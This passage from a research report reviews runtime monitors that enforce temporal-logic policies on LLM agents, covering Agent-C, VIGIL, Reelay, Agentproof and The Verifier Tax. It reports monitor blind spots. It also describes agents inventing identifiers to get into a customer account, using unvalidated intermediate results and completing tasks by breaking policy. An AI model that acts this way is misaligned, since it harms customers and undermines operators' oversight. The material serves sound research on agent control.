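All these methods assume a single sequence of states. A shop that divides the work between several agents may not have one. Suppose one agent handles approvals and another issues payments. At 10:00 the manager withdraws approval for a refund, and the first agent sends the second a message about it. The second agent issues the refund at 10:01 and receives the message at 10:02. A log sorted by time shows the refund after the withdrawal, but the second agent had no access to that information when it paid.

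Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, proposes a logic that takes this into account. Its conditions may refer only to events that are causally visible to the agent making the decision, meaning the agent's own past events and those that could have influenced it through a chain of messages. Conditions can use past operators such as "since" and can refer to another agent's latest visible event and selected variables stored there. The agent evaluates the condition itself to decide which branch of a program to take or whether to repeat a loop. Bollig proves that this local evaluation gives the value that the logic's definition requires.

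Under the logic, the payment agent would therefore be correct to evaluate `approved` as true at 10:01, but the customer would still receive a refund without a valid approval. To prevent this, the payment agent has to query the approval agent before paying, and the approval agent must not accept a withdrawal until the payment has finished, because the manager could otherwise withdraw the approval while the reply is on its way.

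Sums have the same problem. If two agents each issue a refund of 300 euros before hearing from the other, both stay within a cap of 500 euros by their own records, but the total is 600. The shop can keep the total in one place and make both agents wait for it, or give each agent its own limit of 250 euros. Separate limits need no messages but are stricter, since they would block a single refund of 300 euros that the shared cap allows.

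### From plain language to a formula

A shop's rules usually begin as sentences in a policy document, and someone has to turn them into formulas. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can do this for household robots. The prompt contained a safety rule in English, the objects in the room, and a list of propositions the model could use. A program then compared the model's formula with a reference formula and counted it as correct only if both accepted exactly the same traces.

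In a later version of the results, Claude Opus 4.7 produced an equivalent formula for 76.4 percent of the rules and GPT-5.5 for 71.4 percent. Newer models now exist, but two older ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1, scored higher in this test, at 82.1 and 84.5 percent. Almost all the formulas from the four models were valid LTL, so a syntax check would have caught hardly any of the mistakes.

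Even the best of these rates is too low for unchecked use. If a model translates each rule correctly with probability 0.764, and the errors are independent, it will translate all ten rules in a set correctly about 7 percent of the time.

The paper's appendix shows that state invariants were harder to translate than rules about order for an earlier group of models, even though invariants use only one temporal operator.

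| Model | State invariants translated correctly | Ordering rules translated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.7% | 99.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4% | 96.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.2% | 95.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.9% | 94.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 18.7% | 74.8% |

Zhan and colleagues trace many of the errors to invariants with a condition. The models did better on rules that always apply, such as "never put food on the floor", than on rules like "if the stove is on, paper must not be nearby", which require the model to identify the condition, connect it to the right objects and make the rule apply whenever the condition holds. This can't be the whole explanation, because most of the ordering rules have a condition too. But many of the ordering rules concern a single appliance, as in "if the oven is on, it must eventually be turned off", while the invariants often relate two objects.

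The wording of the rules may also have played a part. One of them forbids placing a fire source next to something flammable while the fire source is on. The reference formula is

`G(on(fire) → ¬next_to(flammable, fire))`

The English sentence forbids an action, but the formula forbids a state, whoever caused it. A model that wrote a rule about the robot's own actions would have interpreted the sentence reasonably and still been marked wrong. The formula also reverses the order of the two objects, so the checker would reject a literal translation unless it treats `next_to` as symmetric. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect disagreements about wording rather than mistakes about safety.

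A correct formula can still miss a danger that the recorded state leaves out. In one of the team's simulations, a robot planned to pick up a wine bottle and then open an overhead cabinet. The plan looked safe, but the robot caused a collision when it opened the cabinet with the bottle in its hand. A rule against collisions would need the objects' positions, which the plan did not contain.

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had models invent their own propositions, whereas SENTINEL supplied a list. They gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each, and judged the 450 formulas by hand. The share correct at the first attempt ranged from 63 percent for GPT-5 mini to 83 percent for GPT-5.2. The most common faults were leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases) and badly formed propositions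 (29), such as those that combined several conditions or had a "not" built into them.

The hardest requirement, with only 17 percent correct, permitted a manual override except under two conditions. A similar rule for the refund agent would be "refunds are allowed unless the order is in dispute". The typical mistake was to write

`G(¬disputed → refund_allowed)`

This formula applies only when there is no dispute, so it accepts a state in which the order is in dispute and refunds are allowed. The shop needs `G(refund → ¬disputed)`, an ordinary state invariant.

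Asking the same model several times doesn't reliably reveal such errors. GPT-5.2 was correct most often on the first attempt, but its answers varied most in form, partly because it wrote equivalent formulas in different ways. Agreement between models doesn't prove that a translation is right either, because several models made the same mistake about the override.

There is less evidence on translating lists of allowed changes. The closest comes from the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes actions by their preconditions (guards, in the sense used earlier) and effects. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of translations from English into PDDL had the right meaning. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for LTL, because the tasks and models differ and a planning description may contain many actions that all have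 to be right. The survey identifies writing the specification as the bottleneck for verifying agents.

People therefore need to check the translations, and short examples are a practical way to do it. A manager who can't read LTL can still say whether the agent should be allowed to refund an order in dispute. Running that state through both formulas shows that the first accepts it and the second rejects it. She can also decide which of the twelve possible changes between the order table's four statuses to permit. A temporal formula can't be reviewed from a complete list like this because it may apply to traces of any length. Forbidden states and allowed changes may therefore be easier to review, even where they are harder for language models to write.

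## What tests on language-model agents have found

A monitor with correct rules and reliable facts may still block so much that the agent gets little done. Several teams have measured both violations prevented and work completed, mostly with temporal rules and monitors that check each call before it runs.

### Ordering rules in a shop and at an airline

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* describes a monitor named Agent-C. Its rules can require one tool call to come before or after another, or require every call to a given tool to meet a condition. The conditions may refer to the call's arguments, the results of earlier calls and the current data in the shop's systems.

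One printed rule allows the agent to call `get_order_details` only after a call to `find_user_id_by_email` has found a user, and only if that user owns the order. The policy behind the rule also lets customers identify themselves by name and postcode, so the rule as printed is stricter than the policy.

Another printed rule is looser than the policy it is meant to enforce. The policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has, but the formula accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its name, so the refund tool would have to check who owns the card.

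When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and runs an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. If the solver proves that no continuation of the trace can satisfy the rules, Agent-C rejects the call because it would complete a bad prefix. Agent-C allows the call if the solver finds one acceptable continuation, even one that depends on a later lookup succeeding, so the agent can still enter a dead-end state.

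After a rejection, the model tries again. If the model's parameters are public, Agent-C can regenerate only part of the call, but with a commercial model it has to request the whole call again.

The team tested Agent-C on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. They also wrote 17 adversarial tasks for each setting, in which the user wants something the policy forbids. They compared Agent-C with an agent that had no monitor and with two other systems:

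- DynaGuard is a language model that reads the policy in English and judges each call.
- AgentSpec uses rules with a trigger, a predicate and an enforcement action. For the refund agent, the trigger could be a call to `issue_refund`, the predicate "the amount is over 100 euros", and the enforcement action a request for a manager's approval.

The same policies were written in AgentSpec's language, and AgentSpec was set to reject any call that violated them. The table gives average compliance for models with public parameters, and the share of retail tasks that one of them, Qwen3-32B, completed while complying with the policy.

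| Monitor | Compliance, average | Retail tasks completed, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.79% | 25.52% |
| DynaGuard | 73.8% | 9.57% |
| AgentSpec | 82.27% | 37.39% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.31% |

The 100 percent follows from the design, because Agent-C never runs a call that its solver has rejected. It confirms that the program enforces its rules but doesn't establish whether they are right. The completion rates are more informative. With Agent-C, they rose from 71.8 to 75.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1 to 70.6 percent for GPT-5, both commercial models from 2025. Some of these gains may come from tasks that the agent had previously finished by breaking a rule, which don't count as completed.

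The gap between AgentSpec and Agent-C may not be due to temporal logic alone, because the paper says that monitoring systems like AgentSpec also cannot express conditions on the data that tools read or change. The refund rule needs such data but no temporal operator, because it compares the proposed payment method with the one on record. AgentSpec might have done much better with access to the order database and a history variable for the identified customer.

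### Rules taken from skill documents

Many agents use skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools, often from another company. A skill's documentation contains rules in English, such as "validate the output before handing it over". *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) translates these rules into temporal formulas and enforces them with an SMT solver. It blocks any call that breaks a prohibition or a precondition. If a rule requires something to happen later, VIGIL checks at the end of the run whether it happened.

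Their main example is an agent that processes video from a car. It estimates how the camera moved, uses the estimate to find moving objects, and checks the format of the final result. One rule applies to every intermediate product x that needs validation:

`G ∀x (needs_validation(x) ∧ consume(x) → O valid(x))`

In the recorded run, the agent checked the final result but never the motion estimate. Each call was acceptable on its own, and the final result passed its format check, but the agent broke the rule when it used the unchecked estimate. To catch this, a monitor needs a set of validated products, like the refund agent's set of approved orders.

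On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL caught 95.8 percent of the violations, and 89.6 percent of its alarms were correct. These figures give an F1 score of about 92.6, 15.8 points above that of the best competing system. The share of correct alarms would fall if violations were rarer in ordinary use than in these runs. VIGIL also found 34 confirmed violations in 216 runs of real skill packages. One came from a defect in how NVIDIA's skills work together, which the maintainer acknowledged.

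The competitors included AgentSpec and Progent, two monitors that Li and colleagues describe as checking individual calls without the memory to enforce rules about earlier events. The comparison therefore supports giving a monitor memory, but it doesn't show that the memory has to come from a temporal formula.

AgentLTL uses one set of first-order temporal rules to score finished runs, block calls and train models. When it blocked calls and warned the agent, compliance improved for five of seven models. In a separate test, the compliance score served as a reward in training, and accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and compliance by 17.5 on task patterns that had not appeared in training. Such training could reduce how many calls a monitor has to block, but it does not guarantee that the next call will follow the rules.

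### Two monitors on one workflow

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, runs a temporal monitor and an ordinary program side by side with an agent that responds to computer incidents. The agent collects diagnostics, saves a checkpoint, repairs the system and sends a report to someone outside.

The temporal monitor, Reelay, checks this condition at every step:

`(repair → (O[0,6] approval ∧ O[0,3] checkpoint)) ∧ (report → ¬secret)`

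The numbers count steps, so a repair needs an approval at most six steps old and a checkpoint at most three steps old. Reelay receives `secret` as a precomputed yes-or-no value, while the other monitor receives only a report's text and destination. That monitor checks the destination against a list of permitted addresses and searches the text for a marker that stands for a secret key.

A script ran the agent through seven sequences containing 34 tool calls, six of them unsafe, without using a language model. Ferrando then repeated the sequences with one or both monitors removed.

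| Active monitors | Unsafe calls that ran (of 6) | Safe calls blocked (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Temporal monitor only | 2 | 0 |
| Report monitor only | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The temporal monitor missed a report sent to an address that wasn't on the list, because it doesn't receive the address. It also missed a secret report wrongly labelled as harmless. The report monitor missed a repair made without approval and another whose approval was seven steps old, because it receives no information about approvals.

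All four misses came from missing or wrong facts. A more expressive logic would not have prevented any of them. Reelay's condition on repairs is also easy to replace. With two history variables that count the steps since the last approval and the last checkpoint, it becomes

`repair → (approval_age ≤ 6 ∧ checkpoint_age ≤ 3)`

Ferrando tested 35 combinations of the two ages, and Reelay allowed the repair in exactly the cases that satisfy this condition. He also compared Reelay with a separately written Python program on all 1,554 possible sequences of up to four steps drawn from six events. The two gave the same verdict at all 5,910 steps, so for this rule, at least on short sequences, an ordinary program worked as well as the temporal monitor.

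Approval expires after a set number of steps, and blocked attempts count as steps. A designer could easily miss that an agent that keeps retrying a blocked repair will therefore make its own approval expire.

In another test, the agent could send a report only if someone had given approval for that particular incident. The scripts contained eight requests to send a report, six of them unsafe, and with full information the monitors decided all eight correctly. When Ferrando removed the incident's identity from the temporal monitor's input, an approval for one incident let through a report about another. When he removed the approvals, the monitors blocked both safe reports.

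Ferrando built these small tests to show that the monitors work together, so the counts don't measure how often real agents misbehave. He also ran a small language model, llama3.2:3b, once through each of four scenarios. The temporal monitor blocked the unsafe calls and let the safe workflow finish, but four runs are far too few to estimate a rate.

### Blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks

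*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports that a verifier intercepted up to 94 percent of unsafe actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. Preventing a violation is of limited use to a customer who still gets no refund. The result has become a prominent argument against relying on runtime blocking, so the study's design deserves a close look.

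The experiment used the same 165 τ-bench tasks as the Agent-C study, with two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the simplest version, the model called tools directly. In the second, it played three roles in turn, planning a step, proposing a call and verifying it. The third added the company's policy rules to the verifier's prompt. The verifier was a language model following instructions and used no formal rules. If it rejected a call, the agent could try again, but after three rejections in one turn the last proposal ran anyway. This happened in only 28 runs, so it had little effect on the results.

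Each combination was run three times, for a total of 2,970 runs. A task counted as completed if the final database matched the correct one, and as safely completed if the agent also broke no rules. A script checked the logs for changes made before the agent identified the customer, irreversible transactions made without the customer's explicit consent, and invented data.

| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Safely completed, no verifier | Completed, verifier with policy | Safely completed, verifier with policy |
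|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The agents safely completed only 0 to 2.6 percent of tasks without the verifier, so the verifier did not cause the low rates of safe completion. With it, the rate was the same in one setting and slightly higher in the other three. The highest rate in the study was 5.3 percent, for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks with the verifier that had no policy rules.

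The 94 percent result is also limited to one model, GPT-OSS-20B, on retail tasks. In the same setting, 93.7 percent of runs contained an invented or unsupported identifier. In one example, a customer didn't want to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and got into an account. The verifier's prompt instructed it to approve every tool that searches for a user, so the 94 percent can hardly include violations in such calls.

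In tests by Sah and colleagues, agents with a verifier completed 21.3 percent of the tasks in runs without any rejection or tool error, and 18.7 percent in runs with a rejection but no tool error. Rejections therefore seem to have had a smaller effect than the paper implies when it concludes that agents rarely recover after one, since most runs failed with or without a rejection. The paper also reports a recovery rate of zero after safety rejections in retail, but that figure comes from three cases.

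The clearest drawback was the extra computation. Agents with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Much of the extra text came from the planning and verification prompts, so using an ordinary program for the check would avoid most of it.

The paper proposes a program that rejects any identifier without a source earlier in the run. In this report's terms, the monitor needs a history variable that holds the known identifiers. It has to include identifiers the customer typed as well as those the tools returned, or the monitor would block the first lookup in nearly every run.

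*Toward Safe LLM Agents* gives the 94 percent finding its lowest certainty rating, "Very Low", because it rests on a single unreplicated study. This rating means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. In the Agent-C tests on the same benchmark, by contrast, stronger models completed most tasks while complying with every enforced rule, and blocking raised the number of completed tasks. The two studies define violations differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but together they are evidence against the idea that blocking must make an agent useless.

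How a monitor responds to a violation probably matters more than the logic it uses to express the rules. Agent-C lets the model propose another call, whereas ProbGuard's strictest setting ended most household runs before the task was done. DynaGuard also rejected calls and let the agent continue, yet Qwen3-32B completed fewer retail tasks with it than with no monitor. This could happen if DynaGuard's judge often rejected acceptable calls.

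### Fifteen policies in seven forms

Some agents follow a workflow graph, in which a developer lists the steps and the permitted moves between them. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that checks such graphs before the agent runs. The program combines the graph with an automaton for each rule and searches every path. It can also use the same automata as monitors while the agent runs.

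The rule language has seven forms. A rule that forbids a call needs an automaton with two states, an "if a, then b" rule needs three, and a deadline of k steps needs k + 2. The other forms are "until", a chain of required steps, and two rules joined by "and" or "or". The team wrote 15 policies for areas such as privacy, payments and software deployment, and all 15 fitted these forms. The paper presents this as evidence that the safety part of LTL is enough for practical agent policies.

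The evidence is weak because the people who designed the language also chose the policies. They made sure the 15 policies used all seven forms, and they acknowledge that they were unlikely to propose requirements that didn't fit those forms. They drew on outside sources, including European data-protection law and the SOC 2 auditing standard, but did not formalise many of the requirements in them. The language has no variables, so it cannot, for instance, require each refund to have approval for the same order. The result shows that small automata can enforce 15 plausible rules, but it doesn't establish what share of a company's requirements they could enforce.

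Agentproof also changes the meaning of "eventually". Its rule `deploy -> F approve` differs from the ordinary `G(deploy → F approve)` by requiring the approval to come before the next deployment, which makes it a safety property.

But the new meaning doesn't match the policy's purpose, which is to require approval for deployments. The automaton accepts a first deployment without approval and reports a violation only when a second one follows. A shop that used this form for refunds would pay the first customer before anyone had approved the payment. A guard, `G(X deploy → approved)`, would fit the purpose, but Agentproof's language has no operators for the past and allows "not" only in rules that forbid a call outright. A designer would need to define an extra label for "any call except a deployment" and use it with "until".

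Searching the graph did have one clear advantage over watching runs, since it could find errors on paths that no run had taken. The team wrote 18 workflows themselves and generated ten random traces for each. In one workflow, the search found that a human review was missing after an e-mail draft, and none of the ten traces had included that path.

### How much memory the published rules need

Four of these papers include rules that a program can enforce. They don't sort the rules into invariants, transition constraints and rules that need memory, so the classification in the table is this report's own. A rule that needs no memory is a state invariant, because the monitor can check it using only the current call and the data it can look up at that moment.

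| Printed rule | Source | What the monitor must remember |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never deletes a database table | Xavier and colleagues | Nothing |
| The video sampling rate is always 6 frames per second | Li and colleagues | Nothing |
| Refunds go to the original payment method or a gift card | *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* | Nothing |
| Reports contain no secrets | Ferrando | Nothing |
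| Reports go only to listed addresses | Ferrando | Nothing |
| A review follows each e-mail draft before the next draft | Xavier and colleagues | One bit |
| An approval follows each deployment before the next one | Xavier and colleagues | One bit |
| Output passes validation before hand-off | Li and colleagues | One bit |
| Motion compensation comes before the search for moving objects | Li and colleagues | One bit |
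| Personal data becomes anonymous within three steps | Xavier and colleagues | A small counter |
| A repair has an approval at most six steps old | Ferrando | A small counter |
| A repair has a checkpoint at most three steps old | Ferrando | A small counter |
| A review and then sending follow each draft before the next draft | Xavier and colleagues | The stage reached |
| Each intermediate product passes validation before use | Li and colleagues | A set of products |
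| The owner of an order is identified before the agent looks it up | *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* | A set of identified users |
| A report has approval for the same incident | Ferrando | A set of incidents |

Of the 16 rules, five are state invariants, none is a transition constraint, and 11 need memory. For eight of those 11, the monitor needs to store only a bit, a small counter or a stage. For the other three, it needs to store a set that may grow during the run. With this stored, the monitor can check all 16 rules without a temporal formula.

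Several of these classifications depend on what a company's systems record. The refund rule counts as an invariant because the order database still contains the original payment method, even though that is a fact about the past. If the login system recorded who the current customer is, the rule on looking up orders would also become an invariant. If the e-mail program gave each message a status, the rule on drafting, reviewing and sending could become a table of allowed status changes. Transition constraints may therefore be absent only because these teams wrote their rules about calls instead of stored statuses.

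The total also depends on how one counts. The table lists the three requirements in Ferrando's formula separately, but it counts the ban on secret reports once, although the ban appears in both of his monitors. For Agentproof, the table includes only the five printed policies. The full set of 15 has three invariants, nine rules that need memory, and three combinations that could be either, when classified by form. Every team chose rules to demonstrate its own system, so the proportions may be quite different in a real company.

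### The comparison between temporal and simpler rules

The test of Agent-C against AgentSpec comes closest to comparing temporal rules with simpler ones, because both systems had the same policies and tasks. But the systems also differed in the data they could use and in how the model produced its next attempt, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of temporal rules. VIGIL outperformed monitors that check single calls, but those monitors lacked memory as well as temporal operators. Ferrando's removal tests don't isolate the effect either, because they compare monitors that enforce different requirements.

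A direct comparison would run the same agent on the same tasks, once with an LTL monitor and once with a monitor that checks forbidden states and allowed transitions. Both monitors would receive the same facts, including the history variables, and respond to violations in the same way. None of the comparisons above isolates the effect of the rule's form.

If the temporal-logic rules and the state-and-transition rules that replace them are exactly equivalent, they should give the same verdicts when tested, as Reelay and the Python program did in Ferrando's check. A test could still show differences in speed and in how often people or models write the rules incorrectly. In SENTINEL's translation test, models made more mistakes with state invariants than with ordering rules, so the simpler form may not lead to fewer errors.

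A more useful test would deliberately leave some history out of the simpler rules, then count the violations they miss and the ordinary tasks they block. The MonPoly replay cannot replace this test because its records contained almost no approvals for the temporal rules to use.
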